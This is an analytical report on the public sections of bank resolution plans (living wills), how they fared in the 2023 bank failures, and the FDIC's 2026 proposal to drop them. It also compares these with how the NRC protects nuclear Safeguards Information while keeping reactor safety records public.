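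A bank needs a reason for each passage it redacts from a document, but it can leave something out of a summary it writes itself without giving any reason. "Overclaiming" is therefore not quite the right word for these omissions. Carmassi and Herring accepted that a bank might not want to name possible buyers for its businesses, since competitors could take advantage. They saw no clear case for leaving out an ownership chart, and their comparison with the banks' websites suggests that at least two of the eleven banks had little to protect.

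The proposed remedies would require banks to give up little secrecy. Carmassi and Herring wanted a sharper definition of a material entity, and an explanation from each bank of how it applied the definition. They also suggested that banks sort their remaining subsidiaries by activity and explain why each group would not matter if the bank failed. Bright and colleagues, the Treasury researchers, wanted a standard data format. Any of these changes would make it harder for a bank to use a definition to avoid disclosure, though it could still keep its sensitive numbers confidential.

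### The regulators' own criteria

Readers of the public sections also did not know how the regulators judged the full plans. By early 2016 the FDIC had a framework for judging whether a plan would work, whether the company could carry it out, and whether the company had made resolution planning part of how it was run. The FDIC treated the framework as confidential and had not shared it with the public or the banks. The Federal Reserve was still finishing its own version.

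GAO thought this secrecy hurt both groups. Nearly all of the eight large filers that discussed the matter said "credible" was a subjective standard that the regulators had not clearly defined. The banks also could not compare the feedback they received, because it was confidential. Two academics complained that the regulators had failed in 2008 and were now asking the public for too much trust. GAO pointed out that both agencies already publish the manuals their bank examiners use, and recommended that they also publish information about these frameworks.

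GAO's report was dated 12 April 2016. The agencies had already seen a draft and agreed with its recommendations. On 13 April, when they announced that year's rejections, they released a framework with their seven assessment elements. Outsiders could see from it what the regulators looked at, but not the confidential evidence needed to repeat the assessment.

The regulators had also not disclosed how they chose which companies could submit reduced plans. For 2015, they allowed this for 90 of the smaller filers, all foreign banks with limited American operations. They said that explaining how they applied their criteria could reveal confidential information. GAO replied that other companies could not learn how to qualify, and that outsiders could not check whether the regulators were consistent. The 2019 rule later set out publicly which companies may report only their changes.

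Slow reviews also made the public sections less useful, because for most of the year outsiders had no official verdict to compare with a new public section. The regulators took five to 13 months, and about nine on average, to review a plan and give feedback, while companies had to file every year. The 11 largest filers submitted their 2014 plans before hearing what was wrong with their 2013 ones.

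The reviews were slow even though the agencies put many people on them. The Federal Reserve assigned 144 staff to the 11 largest filers' plans in 2015. The FDIC spent about $4.2 million on staff pay for resolution planning in 2014, up from $3.2 million in 2012. Officials at both agencies told GAO that they mostly agreed on the facts and the hard part was deciding what to do about the problems and wording the feedback. GAO recommended more time between filings, which the 2019 rule provided through two-year and three-year filing cycles.

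### Evidence from financial markets

Investors might have learned something from living wills without asking questions at conferences. If they used to expect the government to rescue a large bank, they would have accepted a lower return for investing in it. A living will that made a rescue less likely should then raise the bank's funding costs.

Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, tested this for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They measured each bank's average cost of capital as

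cost of capital = (E/V) × cost of equity + (B/V) × cost of other debt + (D/V) × cost of deposits,

where E is equity, B is debt other than deposits, D is deposits, and V is the total of the three. They took the two debt costs from the banks' interest payments. For equity, they worked out what return would make analysts' earnings forecasts consistent with the current share price.

The study covers 159 banks from 2009 to 2016, of which 23 became subject to the living will requirement in stages during 2012 and 2013. No bank outside the requirement resembles JPMorgan, so the study compares each of the 23 with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of banks not subject to the requirement. The weights are chosen so that the mix's cost of capital tracks the real bank's before the requirement begins. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect of the requirement.

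The gap averaged 22 basis points (0.22 percentage points), about a tenth of the banks' funding costs. Multiplied by the size of each bank, this came to roughly $42 billion a year, of which Citigroup accounted for about $14 billion. (The staff report's text attributes that figure to Wells Fargo, but its table and *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, attribute it to Citigroup.) The effect was larger for banks that had posed more systemic risk in 2011, and there was no detectable effect on the cost of deposits. Both results fit the theory, since a bank whose failure would do more damage is more likely to be rescued, and deposit insurance protects depositors whether or not that happens. The abstract of the journal version, Cetorelli and Traina (2021), reports the same 22 basis points.

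But the match between the banks was imperfect, because the treated banks had on average about four and a half times the market value of their synthetic controls. The largest banks also faced new stress tests and tougher capital and liquidity rules in these years. The staggered start dates help separate the effect of living wills from that of the other reforms, though probably not completely. Cetorelli and Traina regard 22 basis points as a lower bound, because living wills should also make banks safer, which would lower their funding costs.

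The study measures the effect of the whole regime, not of the public section alone. The 23 banks had to publish a summary, but they also had to write a full plan, submit it for review and face possible sanctions. Cetorelli and Traina mention public disclosure as one reason to take the regime seriously, but their design cannot separate its effect from that of the other requirements. The effect also begins with the filings of 2012 and 2013, whose public sections readers found nearly useless. If living wills did change investors' expectations that early, the existence of the regime seems a more likely cause than anything the banks wrote for the public.

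Testing the effect of the public section alone would require comparing banks that published different amounts but told their regulators the same things. The February 2015 guidance comes fairly close to allowing this, since regulators asked only some of the filers for more public detail, but those companies also faced new demands about their confidential plans.

Other market evidence gives less reason to think that investors changed their minds. Allen, Cyree and colleagues, in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail after the Dodd-Frank Act*, looked for falls in bank share prices as the government moved to end its implicit guarantee. They found a very limited reaction, even among the largest banks. An event study detects sudden surprises well but could miss a change that builds over several years, like the one Cetorelli and Traina estimated. The two results may be compatible, but neither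 is evidence that investors learned much from the public sections.

### A public section from 2025

By the late 2010s outsiders could at least use the public sections to argue about strategy. Carmassi and Herring had not tried to assess the strategies in the 2012 sections, because most were too general to be informative. *Resolution Plans and Resolution Strategies*, an article in the European Business Organization Law Review, draws on the eight largest US banks' sections from 2015, 2016 and 2017. It credits the planning requirement with more rational group structures and better preparation for insolvency. But it also criticises the fact that almost all the banks chose a single point of entry, which might be neither rapid nor orderly.

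American Express's 2025 public section is 27 pages long, slightly shorter than the shortest of the eight from 2015, which is not surprising for a much smaller company. It can't show how the largest banks write their public sections today, but its account of the strategy and the improvements since 2017 covers much of what the regulators asked the large filers to add in 2015.

The main details missing from the public sections are numbers. Bright and colleagues could not judge the parent companies' finances from the 2015 sections, and American Express leaves out the timetable and cash needs of its planned sale. When regulators questioned the plan in September 2026, a reader could easily have guessed that the single buyer was the problem, but could not have confirmed this from the public section.

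## What happened to the plans when banks failed in 2023?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served many technology companies, filed its first living will with the FDIC in December 2022. On 9 March 2023 the FDIC learned that the bank might fail, and California's banking regulator closed it the next day. Signature Bank of New York failed on 12 March and First Republic Bank, also in California, on 1 May. The only American bank failure larger than these three was Washington Mutual's in 2008. Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank with operations around the world, also collapsed in March 2023.

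The three American banks were subject to the rule for IDI plans, which assume that the FDIC takes over the insured bank. In a bankruptcy, a company's own managers help carry out the plan. After an FDIC takeover, the FDIC would do most of the work, so a plan could help only if it contained what the FDIC needed and the right staff had read it.

### What Silicon Valley Bank had filed

According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the agency takes about four months to complete its initial review of a plan. When SVB failed, the FDIC had held its plan for about three months and had not yet sent the bank any comments.

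Officials in the division that reviews the plans called SVB's plan immature because it had never been through a round of feedback. FDIC officials had already told the GAO that the plan did not list potential buyers for the whole bank, for particular portfolios or for separate parts of the business. They said it also lacked detail on crisis communications, how much cash the bank would need in a failure and where that cash would come from.

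These gaps were in SVB's full plan, which the public section only summarises, so the summary could not have included a list of buyers or an estimate of cash needs. Readers of any public section cannot tell from a short summary whether the bank is keeping its work confidential or has not done it. For example, American Express leaves the cash needs of its planned sale out of its summary, and an outsider will probably assume that the figures are in the confidential part.

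The FDIC then improvised. On Friday 10 March it moved SVB's insured deposits, but not balances above the insurance limit, into a new institution, the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara. On Sunday the government invoked the systemic risk exception, which frees the FDIC from its usual duty to resolve a bank in the cheapest way. The FDIC set up a bridge bank and transferred all the deposits to it, insured or not. First Citizens Bank agreed to buy the deposits and loans on 26 March. Gould, the head of the OCC, later guessed that neither SVB nor the FDIC had planned for this sequence, and the Inspector General's account gives no reason to doubt him.

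Some of the FDIC's own staff had not seen the plan either. One division reviews the largest banks' plans and leads their resolution, while another, the Division of Resolutions and Receiverships, supplies much of the practical experience. The FDIC had held SVB's confidential plan for three months, but the second division, whose staff would have to help use it, got access only on 9 March, the day before the bank closed. Its officials told the Inspector General that knowing too little about the bank's staff, technology and operations hindered their first response. The delay seems to have come from poor coordination rather than deliberate secrecy.

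### Signature and First Republic

| Bank | Assets at failure | IDI plan | Warning | What the FDIC did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion | First plan, filed December 2022, review unfinished | 1 day after the FDIC learned of a possible failure | Created a bank for insured deposits, then a bridge bank, and found a buyer after 16 days |
| Signature | $110.4 billion | None, first plan due June 2023 | 2 days after the FDIC learned of a possible failure | Created a bridge bank and sold most of its deposits and some of its loans after 8 days |
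| First Republic | $229.1 billion | Third plan, filed December 2022, review unfinished | 52 days after heavy withdrawals began | Sold it to JPMorgan Chase on the day it closed |

The FDIC was partly responsible for the missing and unfinished plans. In November 2018, after Congress had loosened the requirements for 165(d) plans, the agency suspended IDI filings while it reconsidered its own rule. It ended the pause in January 2021 for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and the first plans came due almost two years later. The FDIC Office of Inspector General estimated that, without the pause, SVB and First Republic would probably have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021. The FDIC would then have had time to find the gaps in SVB's plan and ask the bank to fill them.

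First Republic had the most mature plan of the three banks and the most orderly failure, with a sale on the day it closed and no systemic risk exception. But the FDIC also had by far the most warning, with 48 days between the first heavy withdrawals and the start of the sale process. Its staff used that time to write their own strategy for the bank. Nobody can tell from one case how much the bank's plan contributed to the outcome.

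Signature's case gives more reason to doubt that advance planning determines much of what happens when a bank fails. In November 2022 FDIC staff held a discussion exercise about how the bank might fail. They concluded that the FDIC would probably have to liquidate it, because so many of its deposits were uninsured. When Signature failed four months later, the FDIC instead kept it running and sold much of it.

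Officials mostly pointed to the agency's own preparations when they told the Inspector General what had gone well. Before the failures, it had updated the legal documents for chartering a bridge bank and set up a programme for finding chief executives. Both helped it get two bridge banks running quickly. It also had pay packages ready to persuade thousands of employees to stay. These preparations would work for almost any large bank and did not depend on what a particular bank had written about itself.

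FDIC management accepted all 11 of the Inspector General's recommendations, though it maintained that its response had been effective despite the speed of events. The Inspector General, however, concluded that current and thorough plans would have made the response easier. The agency had also been short of staff to produce them, with 28 of the 97 posts in the branch that handled resolution planning vacant at the end of February 2023.

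### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is a better test of planning, because regulators had been working on its plans for years. As one of the world's systemically important banks, it came under Switzerland's "too big to fail" regime, and it also filed 165(d) plans for its American business. The American regulators' findings covered only that business, so they could not show whether the Swiss authorities could wind up the whole group.

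In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the country's other global bank, to take over Credit Suisse instead of using the plan. A few days later the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that winding up such a bank under the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage (quoted in Gould 2026, *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). Her comment does not show that the plan would have failed. The authorities judged that using it would be worse than a merger, and because they chose the merger, nobody knows whether they were right.

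However, the bail-in that Swiss planning relied on might have failed in practice. In a bail-in, the authorities make bondholders absorb losses while the bank stays open, typically by turning their bonds into shares. American investors owned some of Credit Suisse's bonds, and US securities law restricts how a company can issue new shares to them.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, reported that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission foresaw legal challenges to a bail-in, which imposes losses on a bank's bondholders. FDIC chair Travis Hill drew attention to this in his October 2025 speech, *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*. He argued that if regulators cannot be sure of imposing those losses, the whole single point of entry strategy comes into question for banks that rely on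 a bail-in. The FSB was setting up a task force on the problem, chaired by the FDIC.

JD Supra's *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty* contrasts the FSB's continued support for stronger planning with the growing doubts among American regulators. The Credit Suisse case can support either view. Credit Suisse's plan gave the authorities a legal alternative when they negotiated the merger, but they did not want to use it in a week when other banks were also failing.

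### Was the plan bad, stale or written for the wrong failure?

SVB's plan was clearly poor, but a poor plan can explain what happened at only one of the four banks. Officials had a weekend to find a buyer for SVB, and a list of possible buyers and an account of the bank's cash needs would have helped them. Signature had no plan, and First Republic's had been through earlier rounds of review.

The plans came too late, in large part because of the pause in filings, and this mattered more than how out of date they were. SVB's plan was three months old when the bank failed, which is recent given that banks now file every two or three years. Its figures on deposits and cash would have been out of date within hours of a run, but so would the figures in any written plan. The FDIC's internal planning documents were a bigger problem, because staff had not had time to update them with the banks' December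 filings.

The best-supported explanation is that the planning assumed a slower failure. Before 2023, the FDIC had sketched a timeline of how a large regional bank might typically fail. The agency would put the bank on a watch list 270 to 540 days before it closed, begin heightened monitoring up to 270 days before, and use the last 90 days to prepare the documents and compare the costs of different options. The FDIC had SVB and Signature on its watch list for almost a year, but it never began heightened monitoring of either bank, and the last stage took one day for SVB and two for Signature.

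In November 2022 a senior FDIC official told an advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail because it ran out of cash, and would fail fast. The agency's planning papers for SVB and Signature also mentioned the risk of having little warning. Even so, under the working guidance, the two divisions didn't have to agree who would do what until the heightened monitoring stage.

Credit Suisse's plan seems to have addressed the failure of one bank, but the authorities also had to consider how that failure would affect other banks. The American government faced the same problem when it invoked the systemic risk exception for SVB and Signature. Officials who fear a wider panic may be reluctant to use a plan even if it describes an orderly way for a bank to fail.

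A better plan would still have helped at SVB, especially if staff in both divisions had read it. It might have sped up the sale and reduced confusion, but it could not have given the FDIC more than a day's notice.

### What a better public section could have changed

A better public section would not have helped the FDIC sell SVB, because the agency already had the full plan. It could only have helped before the failure, by influencing investors, depositors or the bank's own board. If SVB had published, every year or two from 2019, how much of its deposits was uninsured and how much cash it could raise in a day, investors might have pressed it to hold more cash. Martin Gruenberg, then an FDIC board member, had already described the general danger in a 2019 speech, saying that regional banks' reliance on uninsured deposits would make them very risky to resolve.

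Publishing the same cash estimates for the first time in December 2022 might have started the run three months earlier. Regulators have a reasonable case for withholding such estimates when a bank is already weak. The case for publishing them is much stronger while a bank is healthy, but a healthy bank has little reason to volunteer them.

A safer improvement would be to publish facts about the planning. SVB could have disclosed that this was its first plan, that regulators had not yet reviewed it and that it named no buyers. These facts would not have helped a competitor or a thief. They might have worried some depositors, but investors and Congress would have learned that planning for a $209 billion bank had barely started. The FDIC could have published similar facts for every bank under the rule, including Signature, which had not filed anything.

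### The FDIC's retreat

The FDIC at first responded to the failures by tightening its requirements. *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024), a rule it issued in July 2024, required banks with at least $100 billion in assets to file full plans and prove certain capabilities. These included the ability to fill a virtual data room, a secure online collection of documents for potential buyers to study before they bid. The rule also favoured strategies built around a bridge bank.

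Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, voted against the rule. After he took over the agency in 2025, he said that the rule reflected the "wrong lessons" from 2023, as American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards* reported. That April, the FDIC waived much of the rule in a published FAQ. Banks no longer had to build their plans around a bridge bank or analyse a hypothetical failure in detail. The FDIC also stopped judging whether the plans were credible, but it kept the emphasis on data rooms.

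Hill explained the reasoning in an October 2025 speech published by the FDIC. He regards a bridge bank as a costly last resort because customers and staff leave while the government looks for a buyer. Both SVB and Signature lost deposits and value after they failed. The best outcome is usually a sale over a weekend, which requires the FDIC to have accurate data that bidders can examine immediately. Potential bidders had told the agency they wanted complete data rooms, recent cash figures and internal risk reports. Bidders without this information offer less to cover the uncertainty, and the deposit insurance fund pays the difference.

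A month after SVB failed, he had made the related argument that the FDIC and the buyers would decide during the crisis how to resolve a regional bank, whatever the bank had written beforehand. The evidence from 2023 mostly supports him. The banks' written strategies do not appear to have guided any of the three resolutions, and missing information slowed at least one. The data room is also a sensible form of supervised access, since selected bidders can see much that the public can't.

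The FDIC went further at the end of 2025, letting the insured banks owned by the eight largest US groups file a much shorter update instead of the full IDI plans due by July 2026 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). It reasoned that those banks would stay open under a single point of entry strategy, and that the groups already filed detailed 165(d) plans.

### The June 2026 proposal

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board proposed to make the retreat permanent, in a vote that ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported as unanimous. Banks would file "resolution submissions" instead of plans. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) describes the main changes:

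| | Rule adopted in 2024 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | 48, with at least $50 billion in assets | 32, with at least $100 billion |
| Frequency | Every two or three years, with updates in between | Every three years, with notices of material changes |
| Strategy and failure scenario | Required for banks with at least $100 billion | Dropped |
| FDIC's judgement | Whether the plan is credible, with formal findings of weaknesses | Whether the submission meets the requirements in all material respects |
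| Public section | Required | Dropped |

The proposal would add requirements for banks to map their computer systems, state the times of day when they stop processing deposits and loan payments, and identify key employees who also work for an affiliate. The FDIC would need this information on the night of a failure to stop or redirect the movement of money. Overall, it expects the proposal to halve the paperwork for each submission.

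The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026) gives this shift from strategy to operations as the reason for removing the public section. The explanation is partly convincing, because a map of a bank's computer systems could help an attacker and there would be no strategy left to summarise. But banks would still submit financial information and describe their corporate structure, both of which public sections have covered since 2012. The FDIC's reason does not explain why the public should lose a summary of those as well.

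A companion proposal would charge large banks less for deposit insurance if they prepare for failure. Sullivan & Cromwell report that a bank would get 0.5 basis points off its rate for passing a data room test, and another 0.5 for giving the FDIC temporary access to certain data and systems. For a bank charged on a base of $200 billion, each discount would be worth $10 million a year. The test would be voluntary, and the FDIC would drop capabilities testing from the planning rule.

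### Gould's criticism and the case against the proposal

Gould voted for the proposal but wants it to go further. In his January 2026 remarks, he argued that the FDIC exists to resolve failed banks and should not ask the banks to work out how to do it. In the European Union, the resolution authorities write the plans themselves using data from the banks, and the proposal would bring the American system closer to that. Gould could find no clear evidence that IDI plans had helped the FDIC with any large bank, and he thought the agency should have spent the money on improving its own ability to run an auction.

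Gould's criticism of the IDI plans' record is fair, but the FDIC had not finished reading SVB's plan when the bank failed, so the case is weak evidence about what a reviewed and corrected plan could do. Gould also cited an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that resolving failed banks had cost at least $45 billion extra over fifteen years, and worried that planning had contributed. The FDIC began requiring IDI plans during that period, but only from large banks, and it suspended the requirement for more than two years. The timing alone does not show that planning raised the costs.

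Gould thinks the public knows too little about bank supervision. In January he complained that the official inquiries had not given people a clear view of how the FDIC resolved the three banks. At the June board meeting where he voted to abolish the public section, he warned that regulators had long made too much supervisory information confidential, which can hide changes in policy and frustrate accountability (Gould, 2026, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). The warning and the vote are compatible if he considers the public sections worthless, and the earlier studies of them would give him some support.

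Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that day that some welcomed the cuts but that concerns lingered. The events of 2023 suggest at least two objections. The first is that the FDIC is again pausing IDI filings while it rethinks its rule. It did the same in 2018, which is partly why it had no plan from Signature and only an unreviewed first plan from SVB. It has now exempted every covered bank from filing in October 2026 and throughout 2027. The second objection is that if the FDIC collects only operational data and publishes none of it, outsiders will have to trust that the agency has become better prepared. In 2024 its own Inspector General found that its readiness was not mature enough.

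The FDIC had apparently not adopted a final rule by early December 2026. Even if it adopts one soon, the first new submissions will not be due until at least 270 days after the rule takes effect.

### What remains public

The proposal does not affect the 165(d) plans, so large banking groups still have to write a public section for those. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve still publish their feedback letters. Hill has mentioned possible reforms to the 165(d) process, and Cleary Gottlieb warned clients that these might likewise require more operational data and less hypothetical analysis. Gould accepts that Congress requires 165(d) plans but would ask for them only every five to ten years. Neither agency appears to have proposed such a change by early December 2026.

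If the FDIC adopts its proposal unchanged, the public would generally be unable to read even a summary of a living will for a bank of SVB's size. SVB had $209 billion in assets, and the general threshold for a 165(d) plan, which includes a public section, is $250 billion.

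## How are nuclear security plans protected while reactor safety stays public?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial nuclear plants in the United States. It requires a company that wants to run one to plan for both safety (accidents, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power) and security (deliberate attacks, such as sabotage of the reactor or theft of nuclear material). The NRC publishes most of a reactor's safety analysis and safety inspection record, but not the plant's physical security plan, because a guard's patrol schedule would help an attacker far more than an analysis of a burst pipe would.

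Reactor safety and security overlap, because a saboteur would try to cause the same damage that a safety engineer tries to prevent. A public safety document can describe a cooling pump and what would happen if it failed. If the plant's security plan lists the same pump as vital equipment to guard, that list is secret, though an expert could probably work out some of it from the public documents. The NRC can also withhold a safety analysis if it gives site-specific details that would be of real use to a saboteur, because the decision depends on the harm that release could do, whichever department wrote the document.

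### Safeguards Information

In 1980, Congress created Safeguards Information (SGI), a legal category for nuclear security details. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, covers information that specifically identifies a company's detailed security measures, its procedures for tracking the most sensitive nuclear material, or the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. The information qualifies only if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely.

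The NRC's regulations list what counts as Safeguards Information (SGI). According to *Protection of Safeguards Information* in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online version of federal regulations, SGI includes the whole physical security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, and the size and arrival times of response forces. It also includes the document that describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. Site drawings count only if they show features that the public cannot easily see.

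SGI is unclassified, but the NRC explained in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) that people must handle it more like classified information than like ordinary business secrets. The rules apply to anyone who produces, receives or acquires it, whereas a FOIA exemption only lets an agency refuse a request. A nuclear plant operator therefore cannot publish its own security plan without the NRC's permission.

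### Who may read it, and how they must handle it

A reader must have a need to know, pass a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) criminal records check that involves fingerprinting, and be judged trustworthy and reliable, usually after a background check. Until 2005 the NRC could demand fingerprints only from people who got access through power reactor companies, but Congress then extended the requirement to almost everyone the NRC regulates.

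The NRC exempts some officials from the checks, including members of Congress who request SGI for oversight and state and local officials who plan for security incidents. It reasoned in 2008 that fingerprinting these people could delay communication in an emergency and interfere with oversight. Journalists and people who live near a plant are not exempt.

Each page of a protected document must carry a marking at the top and bottom. The first page must name the person who decided that it contains SGI and give the date of the decision. This probably discourages some unnecessary labeling, since a named person has to answer for the label. But only cover letters exchanged with the NRC must show which paragraphs contain SGI, so an official who later wants to release the harmless parts of any other document has to go through the whole document again.

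The NRC has a lighter class, called modified handling, for information that would do less harm if it got out. It introduced the class in orders issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrote it into its regulations in 2008. FindLaw reproduces the rule, which requires the same checks on readers but is more relaxed about storage and computers:

| | Ordinary SGI | Modified handling |
|---|---|---|
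| Typical facilities | Power reactors, fuel factories and stores of spent fuel | Research and test reactors with less sensitive nuclear material |
| Storage when unattended | A locked security container | A locked drawer or cabinet |
| Computers | A machine that is not connected to any network open to unauthorised users | A computer at the facility, with files protected by a password or encryption |
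| When a shipment's schedule can stop being secret | 10 days after the last shipment in a series | 2 days after the shipment, or on departure if news coverage has already revealed it |

Few other kinds of SGI have an expiry date. A document must lose its SGI designation once it no longer meets the criteria, but the rule sets no schedule for checking.

Anyone who breaks the rules can face a civil fine, whether or not they work for a licensed company. A wilful violation is a felony that can lead to prison. Employees must keep protecting the information after they leave their jobs.

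### The legal limits on secrecy

Section 147 also limits the NRC, which must "apply the minimum restrictions needed to protect the health and safety of the public" or national security. The report the agency sends Congress to justify each new SGI regulation or order must include possible alternatives.

The NRC cannot prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of nuclear waste and spent fuel shipments, although it can protect their schedules. It also cannot use section 147 to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. Anyone who thinks the NRC has applied the section too broadly can sue under FOIA, and the judge decides the question afresh.

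These limits are strict as written, but the NRC has mostly judged for itself whether it meets them. When it proposed to widen the SGI rules in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005), it called the new requirements the minimum it believed necessary "in the current threat environment". It argued that released information could weaken deterrence and help an attacker plan. That is a good argument for keeping some information secret, but it does not show that a narrower rule would have failed.

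Few outsiders commented on the NRC's revised proposal. Of the ten comment letters the agency received, six came from industry, two from states, one from a university with a research reactor and one from an individual. Congress had also lost one of its ways to check how the NRC was using SGI. Section 147 originally required a quarterly report on how the NRC was applying every SGI regulation and order, but that requirement lapsed in May 2000, sixteen months before the September 11 attacks led the NRC to expand the SGI category.

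The NRC made much of that expansion by order. It must invite public comment on a new SGI regulation, but section 147 does not require this for an order. After 2001 it used orders to protect more types of information at more companies, and it did not finish writing the changes into its regulations until October 2008. Under the general SGI rule in the eCFR, it can still impose extra requirements by order on anyone who acquires SGI. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) ordered the company Blue Energy to follow the SGI rules, including those on fingerprinting and background checks.

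Another weakness of the minimum-restriction duty is that the NRC can withhold information under labels other than SGI. One commenter on the 2008 rule suggested that the types and quantities of nuclear material listed on a licence should sometimes count as SGI. The NRC replied that they generally do not, but that it could still withhold them if they raised security concerns. Section 147's limits apply to the powers it grants, so an agency that uses a different label can rely on different and possibly looser law.

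### Supervised access for opponents

People who live near a nuclear plant can ask for a hearing when its owner applies for a licence or a change to one. They must show that they have a stake in the outcome and raise a specific objection, known as a contention. They would struggle to raise one against a security plan without reading it.

The NRC therefore lets potential opponents apply to see SGI before they write their contentions. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued an order allowing this with its notice about changes to the licence of the Perry plant in Ohio. It issued a similar order with its notice on a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky (*Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)*, 2026).

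Opponents still have to pass the FBI and background checks. They must also have a "need to know", which in these cases means that the information is necessary for making or arguing a specific contention and that the reader has the training or knowledge to use it. A local group will probably need to hire an expert. If only the company that produced the information has the document, the company decides whether a reader meets this test, which is awkward because it is usually the group's opponent. If the NRC's staff also have the document, they decide instead. The judge or board running the case settles any dispute.

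Readers then have to keep what they learn confidential, typically under a protective order that sets out who may see the material and what they may do with it. In 2004 Duke Energy wanted to test fuel containing plutonium at its Catawba plant in South Carolina, and the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League challenged the security arrangements. The NRC's licensing board gave the group's lawyer and its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, access to SGI under a protective order, and heard the security evidence in closed session. The NRC approved the test in March 2005. The group could question Duke's evidence in detail, but its lawyer and expert could not tell its members what they had read.

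The NRC does not appear to publish how often opponents have requested or received SGI. It routinely offers the procedure, with at least three such orders in February and March 2026, but the deadlines are tight. In the February case, the NRC (2026) gave people ten days from publication of the notice to request SGI. A national organisation with staff lawyers could meet that deadline, but a group of neighbours might not have seen the notice by then.

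### What the public gets instead

The public used to see more about security at individual plants. In August 2004 the NRC stopped posting security inspection findings on its web pages about each reactor's performance, because it feared the findings could help an attacker. In 2005 Congress required a yearly report on security inspections with a public version, and the NRC later restored very brief results for each plant.

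NRC inspectors grade a problem by colour, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (high significance). The public can generally read both the colour and the details of a safety problem. For a security problem, the NRC publishes only whether it was green or worse. It withholds the details of anything worse than green so that possible attackers do not learn about a plant's vulnerabilities.

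The NRC also publishes an overall rating for each reactor that combines safety and security. NucNet reported that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top of five categories for 2025 and the other five were in the second. Like the published verdicts on living wills, these ratings give outsiders little to check.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 also covers two fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material. The agency did 162 security inspections and made 64 findings. It graded 57 of them green, and only two were serious enough for stronger enforcement action. At the power plants, 41 of the 61 findings concerned cybersecurity.

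The report also gives the results of mock attacks, which the NRC calls force-on-force exercises. Every three years, NRC inspectors visit each site, study how the guards would defend it and write attack scenarios with help from active-duty special operations troops. A mock attacking force then uses simulated weapons and explosives to try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second team defends against the mock attack.

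In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises and judged 30 effective. One was marginal, meaning the attackers reached some but not all of the equipment they needed. In the other two, the plant did not show that it could carry out its defence properly. The NRC does not name the sites in the public report.

From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight such failures, and all of them led to green findings, meaning very low significance. That seems a strange rating for a failed defence. There may be good explanations, such as one guard's mistake that the plant could quickly correct, but the NRC puts the details in a separate enclosure that the public cannot read.

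The trend in the findings is also hard to interpret. The total fell by 48 percent from 2024, which implies about 123 findings that year. The number of inspections fell by only 10 percent, from 180, partly because of a government shutdown, so the NRC found far fewer problems per inspection. Plants may have become more secure, but in June 2025 the NRC also told its inspectors to check only the minimum number of items on each inspection unless a plant was performing badly, which would usually lead them to find fewer problems. The NRC attributes the drop to both fewer problems in several areas and its new approach to inspection.

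Like a living will, the report has a public part and a confidential one. The main difference is that the regulator writes the public part, so a plant cannot leave an embarrassing result out of the totals. The confidential enclosure is marked "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information", a different label from SGI. A fully classified version is also possible, but when the NRC (2026) sent the report to the Senate in June, it said that version was required only if needed.

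### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including its security rules, to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's main response on security is a proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published on 26 June. It would let authorised people discuss SGI over commercially available encrypted systems without first getting NRC approval for the technology. They could also view SGI on networked computers, as long as the information stayed on a protected system.

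The NRC calls its current rules for handling SGI electronically "very restrictive" and poorly matched to the threat, because SGI is unclassified and the rules are meant to stop attackers not working for a government. In 2005 and 2008, it told the public that its requirements were the minimum necessary. Encryption and computer security have improved since then, so those statements may have been correct at the time. Still, the agency did not revisit the question for almost eighteen years, until a presidential order prompted it to.

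These changes would make SGI easier to use for people who already have access, without giving the public more access. Designers of new reactors would benefit most. The NRC wants them to consider safety and security together from the start, so that the building itself provides some of the protection that would otherwise come from guards and fences. That is probably a better way to design a reactor, but it could make it harder to separate public documents from secret ones, because the same drawing might show both how a wall contains an accident and how it delays an intruder.

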